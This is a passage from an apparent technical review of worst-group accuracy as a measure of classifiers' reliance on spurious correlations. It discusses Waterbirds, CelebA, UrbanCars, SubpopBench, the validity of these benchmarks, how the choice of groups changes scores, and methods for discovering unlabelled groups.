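A high worst-group accuracy does not measure robustness to an attribute that was not used to form the groups, a problem discussed in the next section. Even a conclusion limited to the attribute that was used requires accurate labels, because in a test set with few pictures where the attribute conflicts with the class, a small share of label errors can distort the result a lot. Suppose *s* agrees with the class in 95% of the test pictures and 5% of the attribute labels are wrong, at random. Then the attribute actually agrees with the class in half of the pictures labelled as conflicting. The toy model with a noise of 1 would appear to have a worst-group accuracy of 92.0%, when the true figure is 84.1%.

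### Other causes of a low group accuracy

In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give three explanations for a model that often mistakes landbirds on water for waterbirds. The model may be using the whole background, or one object in it, such as a ship. Or it may be using the bird itself but not have learned to recognise landbirds in flight, which may be more common in photographs taken over water and would make the birds appear smaller and in an unfamiliar pose. The group's accuracy could be the same in all three cases, but the remedies would differ. Extra pictures of flying birds would help in the third case but would do little if the model were using a ship.

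Flying birds are an unlikely explanation in Waterbirds itself, because the birds were cut out and pasted onto backgrounds that did not depend on their pose. Landbirds on water should therefore be about as hard to recognise as landbirds on land, so any large difference in accuracy between those two groups must come from the background or from how the bird stands out against it. This is the best defence of the usual inference, but it applies only to comparisons within one class, and worst-group accuracy is usually compared with an average over both classes. It also depends on the birds having been pasted in, because groups that differ in one attribute tend to differ in others in ordinary photographs. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a classifier could use the objects, the colours or the background alone to predict the gender label of the people in several standard photograph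 collections, with accuracy well above the 50% expected by chance. Objects were the most predictive. A gap in accuracy between men and women in such photographs may therefore be caused by something other than the people themselves.

Removing the background is a more direct check of whether a network has learned the core feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), networks trained on Waterbirds did badly on the worst group. One whose training set had no pictures in which bird and background conflicted scored 38.4%. When the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose to nearly 94%. The networks had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but the background had been overriding what they learned, so a low worst-group accuracy does not show that a network has failed to learn the core feature.

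The result was less clear-cut for a different kind of classifier that works on segments of the image. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports the classifier's accuracy on 1,000 Waterbirds test images when it was given the whole image, only the segments it had kept as foreground, or only the rest of the image.

| Input | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
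|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 97.6% | 70.5% | 77.0% | 98.2% |
| Foreground only | 88.7% | 78.1% | 84.1% | 89.3% |
| Background only | 90.6% | 30.3% | 34.5% | 97.3% |

Removing the background lowered accuracy by about nine points where the background had matched the bird and raised it by seven or eight where the two had conflicted, as expected if the model relied on the background. The worst group still had an error rate of 22%, compared with 29.5% on whole pictures. Some of the remaining error may also be due to the background. The error rate was still about ten points higher for landbirds from the water pictures than for landbirds from the land pictures, and pasting the birds onto backgrounds doesn't explain that difference. The foreground segments, which the model had selected, may have included bits of water. But the model misclassified more than one bird in ten even in the easiest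 group, so part of the worst group's error probably has nothing to do with the background.

Serianni and colleagues built versions of Waterbirds in which between 50% and 100% of the training birds appeared against the matching background, and trained 20 networks on each version. When all the birds matched their backgrounds, worst-group accuracy averaged 21%. When half did, so that bird and background were unrelated and the networks had no shortcut to learn from the training set, it averaged only 81%. For that type of network and length of training, 81% is therefore a better baseline than 100%, and a score of 75% is six points below it.

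A rare class can also lower the score. About 15% of the people in CelebA are blond, and a network trained in the standard way can reduce its average error by favouring "not blond" in doubtful cases, for men and women alike. Yang and colleagues found that drawing blond and non-blond faces equally often, without using gender labels, raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 57.6% to 74.1%, which suggests that class rarity matters a good deal. The gain is unlikely to come from less reliance on gender, because balancing the hair colours makes gender a better predictor of them. Calling every woman blond and every man not blond would be right for about 71% of the balanced training pictures, while always giving the same answer would be right for half. On Waterbirds, the same kind of balancing made little difference (69.1% against 70.0%).

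A model can score badly even without having seen the training set. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tested CLIP on Waterbirds by zero-shot classification and found a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%. CLIP may have learned to associate birds with backgrounds from its own training pictures, but "landbird" is also an unusual word, and its text embedding may match landbirds poorly. The score can't distinguish between these explanations. They have better evidence of the background's influence on Qwen3-VL, another vision-language model, which reached 70.6% with an instruction to ignore the background and did significantly worse without it. The pictures and classes were the same both times, so the background must have had some influence on its answers.

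Comparison with a control group is an easy way to address some of these alternatives. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, takes texts that contain a suspected cue but do not belong to the class that usually goes with it. It compares how often the classifier assigns these texts to that class with the rate for texts without the cue. It tests a cue further, by changing the cue itself, only if the first rate is significantly higher. The further tests seem warranted, since the texts with and without the cue may also differ in other ways. In Waterbirds, the equivalent of the first comparison would be to compare how often the model predicts "waterbird" for landbirds on water and for landbirds on land.

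### SubpopBench

Yang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, SubpopBench, of 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, texts and medical records. They tried 16 combinations of settings for each method, repeated the best one three times, and trained more than 10,000 models in all. They distinguish four ways the groups in the training data can differ from those in the test data: a spurious correlation, a rare attribute value, a rare class, and an attribute value missing from the training data. They classify Waterbirds as having the first three, and CelebA as having a spurious correlation and a rare class.

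A spurious correlation, a rare class, a rare attribute value and a missing attribute value can each produce a low worst-group accuracy, but they respond to different remedies. Yang and colleagues divided each network into a feature extractor, which turns the input into an embedding, and a final classifier. Balancing the data for the classifier alone raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1% on datasets where the main problem was a spurious correlation and by 11.9% where it was a rare class. It made no difference where an attribute value was rare and slightly lowered the score where one was missing. Balancing the data for the feature extractor helped only with rare attribute values, by 1.1%. If every low score came from a shortcut, the same remedy would probably work more widely.

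They also compared worst-group accuracy with other measures across their models. It rose with accuracy on a group-balanced dataset. On the datasets they show, it fell roughly linearly as worst-case precision rose. Precision is the share of the pictures a model assigns to a class that actually belong to it, whereas group accuracy is measured only on pictures that belong to the class. Worst-case precision is the lowest value of precision.

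Worst-group accuracy can be higher for one model than for another even when a smaller share of its alarms are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease. One model detects 60 of the 100 and raises 18 false alarms among the 900 healthy patients, so its accuracy is 60% on the sick and 98% on the healthy. Another detects 85 and raises 135 false alarms, so its accuracy is 85% on both. If accuracy does not vary with any other attribute, worst-group accuracy is 60% for the first model and 85% for the second. But 77% of the first model's alarms are correct, compared with 39% of the second's.

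Yang and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of using worst-group accuracy alone, and warn about medical diagnosis in particular. The conflict comes partly from unequal class sizes. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, precision in the example would fall only from 97% to 85%. Unlike worst-group accuracy, precision changes with the share of patients who are sick, so a hospital would have to calculate it for its own patients. The trade-off is a good reason to report both measures, but it has little bearing on whether a model uses a shortcut.

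### Whether the benchmarks measure the same thing

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that different benchmarks often rank training methods in different orders. The rankings should be similar if worst-group accuracy measured how well a method prevents reliance on spurious attributes. The researchers studied eight benchmarks and 22 methods, starting with the published SubpopBench results. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated across methods. Scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in six kinds of setting, were negatively correlated. Deep feature reweighting, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second worst on NICO++.

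They then proposed three tests of a benchmark. Standard training should produce clearly different accuracies in different groups, since otherwise there is no failure to correct. Different methods should receive different worst-group accuracies. And the benchmark should agree most closely with others that pose a similar problem. To decide which benchmarks are similar, they defined a statistic *K*:

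*K* = log [ P(*Y* | *X*, M_RW) / P(*Y* | *X*, M_ERM) ]

Here *X* and *Y* are the pictures and correct labels of the worst test group. M_ERM is a network trained in the standard way, and M_RW is the same network trained with each picture weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. P is the probability that a network assigns to the correct labels. A high *K* means that reweighting makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable. Bell and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the spurious correlation makes the task difficult.

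The table gives their results for seven of the benchmarks. The two middle columns are standard deviations of accuracy, in percentage points. The last column shows how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in *K* grows, so higher is better.

| Benchmark | *K* | Spread across groups, standard training | Spread across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
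| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG, a dataset of photographs from nine broad classes made to study reliance on backgrounds, failed all three tests. The SubpopBench version has no background labels, so its groups are just the nine classes, and networks trained in the standard way are about equally accurate on all of them. These networks may still have relied on the backgrounds, because worst-group accuracy cannot detect a background shortcut unless the groups separate the backgrounds.

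Bell and colleagues checked *K* by altering Waterbirds. It rose when they strengthened the correlation between bird and background or put noise on the birds, and fell when they covered the backgrounds with noise. It became less sensitive when they changed attribute labels at random. These checks support their interpretation, but reweighting by group size also compensates for rare classes and rare attribute values. CheXpert has almost the same *K* as Waterbirds, although Yang and colleagues classify it as having rare classes and rare attribute values but no spurious correlation. A high *K* may therefore partly reflect rare classes and attribute values.

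The disagreement between Waterbirds and NICO++ also looks less puzzling on closer inspection. NICO++ has a *K* of −0.47, and Yang and colleagues do not list a spurious correlation among its problems. Its 60 classes and six settings make 360 possible groups, some with no training pictures, and there are about 49 test pictures per group on average. With so many small groups, the lowest accuracy depends heavily on chance. Bell and colleagues are right that the two benchmarks measure different things, but the reversal in method rankings seems to depend on which set of results one uses. In the main results of SubpopBench, where no method had attribute labels, deep feature reweighting came first on both benchmarks, with 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++.

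Rankings can also change within a single benchmark. Roder and Schweighofer trained the same methods on Waterbirds with and without the conflicting groups and tested them on all four groups each time.

| Method | Conflicting groups in training | No conflicting groups in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deep feature reweighting | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |

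The order of the three is reversed. Deep feature reweighting and group DRO work by giving more weight to the conflicting pictures, so they can't work when the training data has none. A high score describes a model trained on particular data and does not show that the same method will score well on other data.

Bell and colleagues recommend calculating *K* for a new dataset and choosing the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest *K*. This gave the best result on five of the eight datasets they tried, though often by a small margin. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, the method chosen this way reached 59.3%, compared with 58.7% for the method with the best average over all benchmarks. They acknowledge that their tests need group labels, and that a benchmark could pass their implementation of a test without having the property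 the test is meant to detect.

Later papers have extended the criticism to tests that report accuracy on a whole set of unfamiliar pictures. Salaudeen (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argues that many popular test sets lack the harmful changes in spurious correlation that they are supposed to contain, which would explain why standard training often does best on them. The paper calls for researchers to rethink how they assess robustness to spurious correlations. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, which shares two authors with SubpopBench, used a search procedure to find coherent subsets of such test sets where the usual pattern is reversed. In these subsets, some with more than half of the test pictures, models that were more accurate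 on familiar data were less accurate on the unfamiliar pictures. A group's accuracy is also an average, so it could hide such a subset if the attribute that defines the subset is not among the labels.

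## How the choice of groups changes the verdict

### Why splitting a group cannot raise the score

Suppose an evaluator splits a group *g* of *n* test pictures into *k* parts, where part *i* has *n*ᵢ pictures and accuracy *A*ᵢ. The correct answers in the group are those in its parts added together, so

A(g) = (n₁/n) × A₁ + (n₂/n) × A₂ + … + (nₖ/n) × Aₖ

Because the fractions add up to one, A(g) is a weighted mean of the parts' accuracies. A weighted mean can't be lower than its smallest term, so at least one part has an accuracy of A(g) or less. If the evaluator splits the worst group, at least one of its parts scores no higher than the old minimum. If the evaluator splits only other groups, the old worst group remains. Either way, worst-group accuracy stays the same or falls.

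The proof assumes that the test pictures and the model's answers stay the same and that every new group contains at least one picture. It applies only when each new group lies inside an old one, so it doesn't cover a switch from grouping by background to grouping by some other attribute. If every picture is its own group, any model that makes even one mistake scores 0%. A lower score after a split therefore doesn't mean that the model has become worse, and scores from different groupings are not comparable.

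When a group is split into parts, the score can fall further if a part is small. If a group has accuracy A(g) and a part makes up a share *q* of it, the part's accuracy is at least (A(g) − (1 − q)) / q, the value it has when the model classifies everything else in the group correctly. A part containing a tenth of the pictures could therefore have an accuracy of only 50% in a group with 95% accuracy, and 0% in a group with 90% accuracy.

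### A reversal with two models

A finer grouping can also change which of two models scores higher. In this invented example, the pictures contain two spurious cues, a background and an object beside the thing to be classified. Accuracy is the same for every class.

| Background | Object | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the class | Fits the class | 98% | 98% |
| Conflicts | Fits the class | 90% | 70% |
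| Fits the class | Conflicts | 88% | 70% |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 40% | 60% |

Suppose the evaluator has labels only for the background, and 10% of the pictures in each background group also have a conflicting object. Where the background conflicts, model A's accuracy is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85%, and model B's is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 60 = 69%. Both models do better where the background fits (97.0% and 95.2%), so their worst-group accuracies are 85% and 69%. When all four cells are used as groups, the worst-group accuracies are 40% for A and 60% for B. Both scores fall, as the proof requires, but A's falls by 45 points and B's by only 9.

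The score from the background labels also depends on how often the unrecorded object conflicts. If it conflicts in a fraction *s* of the pictures with a conflicting background, model A scores (90 − 50*s*)% on those pictures and model B scores (70 − 10*s*)%. Both score 65% when *s* is one half, so a test set that balanced the objects would not distinguish them.

Under the finer grouping, B has the higher minimum accuracy across groups, but this does not make it the better model for every purpose. A is about 20 points more accurate than B when one cue misleads and about 20 points less accurate when both do. B has the higher average accuracy only if pictures with two misleading cues are about as common as pictures with one.

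### UrbanCars and the Whac-A-Mole problem

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two such cues. Its classes are urban cars (such as sedans and hatchbacks) and country cars (such as pickup trucks and vans). Each picture shows a car cut out of its photograph and pasted onto an urban or country scene, with an urban or country object to its right. Urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and country objects are cows, horses and sheep. Combining the two classes, two kinds of background and two kinds of object gives eight groups.

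In the training set, the background and the object each match the class in 95% of pictures, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of pictures, only the background conflicts in 4.75%, only the object conflicts in 4.75%, and both conflict in 0.25%. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports 4,000 training pictures per class, so both cues conflict in only ten pictures of each class. The classes are equally common, which avoids the class imbalance that complicates Waterbirds and CelebA. In the test set, all eight groups are the same size.

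Li and colleagues report how far accuracy falls below the average when one or both cues conflict with the car's class. The table converts these gaps into accuracies for the two car classes combined. The average weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Training method | Cues labelled for training | Average | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
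| Standard training | None | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Equal-sized groups | Object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

When group DRO used only the background labels, accuracy rose by 9.5 points on images where only the background conflicted and fell by 17.3 points on images where only the object did. When it used only the object labels, the pattern reversed. Li and colleagues named the problem after the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

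An evaluator with only background labels would have missed the loss, because accuracy in the group with conflicting backgrounds would have risen from 79.6% to 89.2% if objects conflicted as rarely as in the training set. Worst-group accuracy over the full set of groups also misses it, because accuracy is lowest where both cues conflict, and it rose there too, from 28.4% to 39.5%. Li and colleagues therefore consider worst-group accuracy too narrow for two shortcuts and report a separate gap for each cue.

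Gaps can also mislead, because a gap can shrink even when accuracy on the conflicting group falls. When group DRO used both sets of labels, the background gap shrank from 15.3 to 10.9 points, but accuracy where only the background conflicted fell slightly, from 82.3% to 80.7%. The gap shrank because average accuracy fell more, by six points.

Adding a second cue to the toy model from the previous section helps explain these numbers. In this version, the network adds up evidence from the car, the background and the object, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The three conflict accuracies for standard training correspond to weights of 1.01 for the car, 0.83 for the background and 0.75 for the object. With these weights, accuracy should be 99.5% when both cues match the car, close to the 99.2% that the published average implies. The cues outweigh the car only when combined, which would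 explain why accuracy collapses only when both conflict with it.

The same calculation for group DRO with background labels gives weights of 0.95 for the car, 0.38 for the background and 0.83 for the object. The background's weight has fallen by more than half, while the object's has risen by only about a tenth. Most of the extra errors on pictures with a misleading object would then occur because the background does less to offset the object, rather than because the model relies more on the object. Li and colleagues say that mitigating one shortcut amplifies reliance on the other, which may overstate the change here.

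Their description better fits the method with equal-sized groups, which discards training pictures until all the labelled groups are the same size. When only the object has labels, this leaves 800 of the 8,000 pictures. The fitted weights are 0.63 for the car, 1.10 for the background and 0.03 for the object. The network seems to have stopped using the object and to rely more on the background and less on the car.

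Methods that guess the groups can have the same problem. JTT's results, for example, depend on which mistakes its first network makes. After one pass through the training set, a standard network's answers matched the background label on 82.6% of validation pictures and the object label on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. JTT with a one-pass first network reduced the background gap to 8.1 points but increased the object gap from 11.2 to 13.3. With a two-pass first network, the object gap fell to 5.3 points and the background gap rose to 23.3.

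Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains on extra pictures with swapped backgrounds or objects. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of change and another layer that sets the weight given to each. It did well on all the conflicting pictures without cue labels for training, but the researchers had to know which two cues to swap and have outlines of the cars and objects.

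Labeling every suspected cue soon becomes impractical. Each two-valued attribute doubles the number of groups, so two classes and ten attributes make 2,048 groups. If three independent cues each matched the class in 95% of images, all three would conflict with it in about one image in 8,000. Many groups would therefore be empty or too small to measure accuracy reliably.

### Larger vision-language models on one cue and two

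The choice of groups also affects whether larger models count as more robust. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) used zero-shot classification to test 194 public vision-language models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They measured average accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars.

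They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tended to do better on CelebA, where the groups are defined using one cue, but not on UrbanCars, where they are defined using two. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor guide to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, scored 86.4% and 31.2% on this measure.

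CelebA and UrbanCars differ in much besides the number of cues, so a comparison within UrbanCars is more informative. In UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both cues fitted the class, 0.49 when only the background conflicted with it, 0.25 when only the object did, and 0.16 when both did. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.61. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models seem to make better use of context, which helps when the context fits the class.

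They also claim that increasing model size lowers worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 4.2 points on average, but the evidence is weak. The figure comes from 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size. The changes ranged from a loss of 48 points to a gain of 35, with 13 losses, 12 gains and one tie. The standard error of the average would be nearly five points even if the comparisons were independent, and they are not, because many use the same models. The results show no reliable benefit from size, but they don't establish that size lowers accuracy.

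The wording of the class texts may also have affected the UrbanCars scores. The texts described urban cars as compact, sports or sedan cars and country cars as truck, jeep or pickup cars. According to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma*, the country class also contains many minivans and SUVs, which none of these words describes well. A model could therefore put a minivan in the wrong class without being misled by the scene. Sarridis and colleagues repeated the test with 80 sentence templates, and the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19. That is still weak, though in their main results they count a correlation of the same size as statistically significant. The correlation was still highest on ImageNet, lower on CelebA and lowest on UrbanCars.

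### Changing what is inside a group

The pictures in a group can change even if the group keeps its label. Group DRO prepares a model for a different mix of groups, but it assumes that the training pictures in each group represent that group well. This is a strong assumption for waterbirds on land, because the Waterbirds training set has only 56 of them.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, changed the make-up of the smallest group between training and test. In their version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in the training set and all seabirds in the test set. In their version of CelebA, the blond men have no glasses in the training set and all wear glasses in the test set. In a set of coloured digits, they rotated the test pictures of one group by 90 degrees. They left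 the other groups unchanged.

Worst-group accuracy fell most on CelebA and the digits. Progressive data expansion (PDE), which starts with a small balanced training set and gradually adds to it, scored highest on the original CelebA and then lost almost 35 points. LISA trains on blends of two pictures.

| Method | CelebA, original | CelebA, changed group | Digits, original | Digits, changed group |
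|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 73.1% | 65.9% |
| LISA | 89.3% | 60.6% | 73.3% | 42.9% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 80.7% | 50.3% | 59.8% | 28.0% |
| PDE | 91.0% | 56.3% | 72.6% | 65.3% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4% | 72.1% | 73.6% | 71.8% |

Average accuracy barely registered the change on CelebA, where blond men are so rare. For group DRO it went from 92.6% to 92.4%.

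Blond men with glasses belong to the group of blond men, so the original score could have hidden a low accuracy on them. But the drops are probably larger than a split of the original test set would show, because the researchers also removed every blond man with glasses from the training set. The experiment therefore tests a model on a kind of picture that was absent from that group in training, which is harder than testing it on a rare kind.

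Jo and colleagues' method prepares for such changes by moving each picture's embedding a short distance in the direction that increases the loss. It then trains on the moved embeddings, weighting the groups as group DRO does. In simplified notation, it chooses the network that minimises

max over β of Σ β(g) × average in g of [ max over z′ of loss(z′, y) ]

where the β(g) are group weights that add up to one, *y* is the correct class, and *z*′ is any point within a distance ε/√n(g) of the picture's embedding. The distance is larger for smaller groups, whose few pictures say less about the rest of the group. With the official Waterbirds counts, it is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

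The method scored highest on all three changed datasets but still lost 18 points on CelebA, so moving an embedding by a limited distance evidently does not make a network fully robust to glasses.

### Corrected labels in Waterbirds

Group DRO scored higher on the changed version of Waterbirds (91.7%) than on the original (90.6%), although the changed version should have been harder. Jo and colleagues' method also seemed to improve, from 90.8% to 93.7%.

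Jo and colleagues trace this to an error in the original labels that earlier researchers had noticed. Three land species, the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark, are labelled "waterbird". A model that correctly recognises a towhee as a landbird therefore loses accuracy in a waterbird group. The changed version had correct labels, so the researchers corrected the original version's labels and tested both methods again.

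| Method | Original groups, original labels | Original groups, corrected labels | Changed group, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.8% | 95.1% | 93.7% |

With correct labels throughout, the change in species lowers the score by 2.4 points for group DRO and 1.4 points for the new method. Correcting the labels is associated with a rise of about four points. Part of that rise may come from differences between training runs, because the 90.6% for group DRO appears to come from an earlier paper. But many of the better methods on Waterbirds differ by less than four points, so their ranking may depend partly on how they treat mislabelled birds.

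Among the other methods, LISA fell from 89.2% to 79.1% when the species changed, PDE from 90.3% to 84.4%, and deep feature reweighting from 90.2% to 89.2%. Their starting scores come from the uncorrected labels. If correcting the labels would have raised those scores too, changing the species lowered accuracy by more than these differences.

### Groups that nobody labelled

Jo and colleagues could use glasses to change the group because CelebA has labels for them, but many datasets have no labels for the attribute that matters. Medical researchers use the term "hidden stratification" when a class contains unlabeled subtypes on which a model performs very differently.

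The chest drain is the older standard example. An X-ray collection may label collapsed lungs but not drains. Suppose 80% of the test patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, and a model detects 95% of collapsed lungs in patients with a drain and 55% in those without. Its accuracy on the whole "collapsed lung" group is 87%. These figures are invented, but the weighted mean hides the failure in the same way in real data. Patients without a drain most need a correct diagnosis, because many of them are still untreated.

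Splitting the test set can't reveal a shortcut if one of the necessary groups is missing. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons had a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the validation pictures of cartons did. ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified 48% of the validation cartons correctly, compared with 76.1% of pictures overall. Splitting these cartons by watermark would have changed nothing, since they were all in the same group. The researchers exposed the shortcut by adding a watermark to every validation picture. Overall accuracy fell to 49.4%, while accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

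When the attribute is present but unlabelled, a program can try to find the groups. An older method, GEORGE, trains a network in the standard way, groups pictures whose embeddings are close together, and then trains a second network to do well on all the groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's mistakes instead. Its method trains a classifier, then sends the pictures the classifier gets right to an "easy" branch and those it gets wrong to a "hard" branch. It then trains the classifier to predict both the class and the branch, and can repeat the split. The resulting tree assigns each new picture a class and a branch.

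The idea is that a network which has learned a shortcut will mostly fail on the conflicting groups. Suppose the attribute fits the class in a share ρ of the pictures, and the first network follows the attribute in all but a share ε of cases. Garg and colleagues show that the share of conflicting pictures among its mistakes is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the attribute disagrees with the label in 72% of the "hard" pictures, compared with 5% of all pictures. If the first network departs from the attribute in 10% of cases (ε = 0.10), the share drops to 32%, and most of the "hard" pictures are ordinary ones. The method therefore works best when the first network relies almost entirely on the shortcut.

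In the experiments, the hard branches received 82% of the landbirds on water in Waterbirds and 73% of the blond men in CelebA. In a set of skin photographs, they received only 47% of the harmless growths without a coloured patch. These figures don't show how many pictures from outside these rare groups the hard branches also received.

A branch of the tree has no name, so someone still has to look at its pictures to work out what they share. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) starts from captions instead. A program writes a caption for each picture, a language model extracts the things mentioned, and clustering merges terms with the same meaning, such as "TV" and "television". The method then checks whether any of these things appears more often in a vision-language model's top results for a search term than in the whole collection. When the search term was "person" and the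 collection was of faces, the share of smiling faces was 12 percentage points higher in one model's top results than in the whole collection.

Parent and colleagues show that errors in the captions need not reverse the result. Suppose the captioner mentions an attribute in a share α of the pictures that have it and a share β of those that don't. The expected observed difference is then (α − β) times the true one, so its direction is correct whenever α is larger than β. The formula assumes that α and β are the same in the top results as elsewhere. If the vision-language model ranks large, clear faces higher, and the captioner detects smiles more often on such faces, smiling could appear overrepresented when it isn't.

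SPELUNKA measures associations in search results, not accuracy. An evaluator could form groups from the attributes it finds, but would then have to label the groups and measure the model's accuracy on each.

### When the method under test supplies the groups

A worst-group score is harder to interpret if the method being evaluated also chooses the groups, because the method could score well by finding uninformative ones. In the earlier invented Waterbirds example, average accuracy on the test set was 87.4% and worst-group accuracy was 65%. If a method divided that test set at random into four large groups, each would have an accuracy of about 87%. Worst-group accuracy would then be about 22 points higher, even though the model's answers were the same.

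Groups based on a model's mistakes can distort the score in the opposite direction. Two models might each have an average accuracy of 90% and make independent errors. On a group consisting of the test pictures the first model got wrong, the first model would score 0% by definition and the second about 90%. Defining the group by the second model's mistakes would reverse the result.

Garg and colleagues use a score on discovered groups to decide how deep to make their tree. They group the validation images by the branch each took at the tree's first split, and take the lowest accuracy among these groups. They keep a deeper tree only if this "pseudo worst-group accuracy" does not fall below the best earlier value by more than sampling error could explain. Using the same few branches at every depth keeps the groups from becoming too small.

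This pseudo score also differs from worst-group accuracy in what it measures. Each branch belongs to a class, so the accuracy in a branch is a form of precision, which Yang and colleagues found can fall as worst-group accuracy rises. Garg and colleagues nevertheless report that their pseudo score closely tracks true worst-group accuracy on their benchmarks. This supports using the score to choose between versions of their tree, but not to compare the tree with other methods, which would produce different groups.

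A fair comparison needs the same groups for every method, fixed before anyone sees the test results. A model outside the comparison could propose the groups, and people could then inspect them and name what the images in each group have in common. RaVL's discovery step, which also looks for features behind a model's errors, raises the same issue. Garg and colleagues return to human-labelled groups for their main comparison on Waterbirds and CelebA, but this is not possible for a dataset without such labels, where discovered groups would be most useful.

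## How worst-group accuracy is defined for image regions

The scores described so far use one answer per image. Varma and colleagues added two scores for vision-language models that use one answer per bounding box. Region overall accuracy is the share of boxes the model labels correctly, and region worst-group accuracy is the lowest such share among the groups of boxes. Both are meant to measure how well a model recognizes individual features, such as a butterfly or the flower beside it.

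### Three meanings of "region-level"

The term "region-level" can refer to three procedures: scoring the model's label for each region, grouping whole images by an object they contain, or identifying which region led to a prediction. Only the first gives region worst-group accuracy.

An invented test set of 100 pictures shows how these procedures differ. Its classes are butterfly and bird, and the spurious attribute is a flower, which appeared mostly with butterflies in the training data.

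| Picture | Number | Whole picture labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly with flower | 25 | 25 (100%) |
| Butterfly alone | 25 | 22 (88%) |
| Bird with flower | 25 | 21 (84%) |
| Bird alone | 25 | 24 (96%) |

Average accuracy is 92%, and image worst-group accuracy is 84%, with birds with flowers as the worst group. Both are ordinary image scores, although computing the second required knowing which pictures contained a flower.

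Grouping pictures by object can be automated. Spurious-Aware Detection, a method that preceded RaVL, runs an object detector on the pictures and compares the model's accuracy with and without each detected object. RaVL's discovery step does something similar without naming the objects. It clusters regions with similar embeddings, so that flowers, for example, end up together. For each cluster and class, it then computes

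gap = *w* × (*p*_in − *p*_out), where *w* = 2 × min(*n*_in, *n*_out) / (*n*_in + *n*_out)

Here *p*_in is the accuracy on the *n*_in pictures of the class that contain a region from the cluster, and *p*_out is the accuracy on the *n*_out pictures that don't. The weight *w* is 1 when the two sets are equally large and close to 0 when one of them is tiny. A cluster containing exactly the 50 flowers would have a gap of 12 points for butterflies and −12 points for birds. RaVL adds the absolute values of the gaps across classes, which gives 24 points. It uses the regions only to sort the pictures and measures every accuracy on whole pictures.

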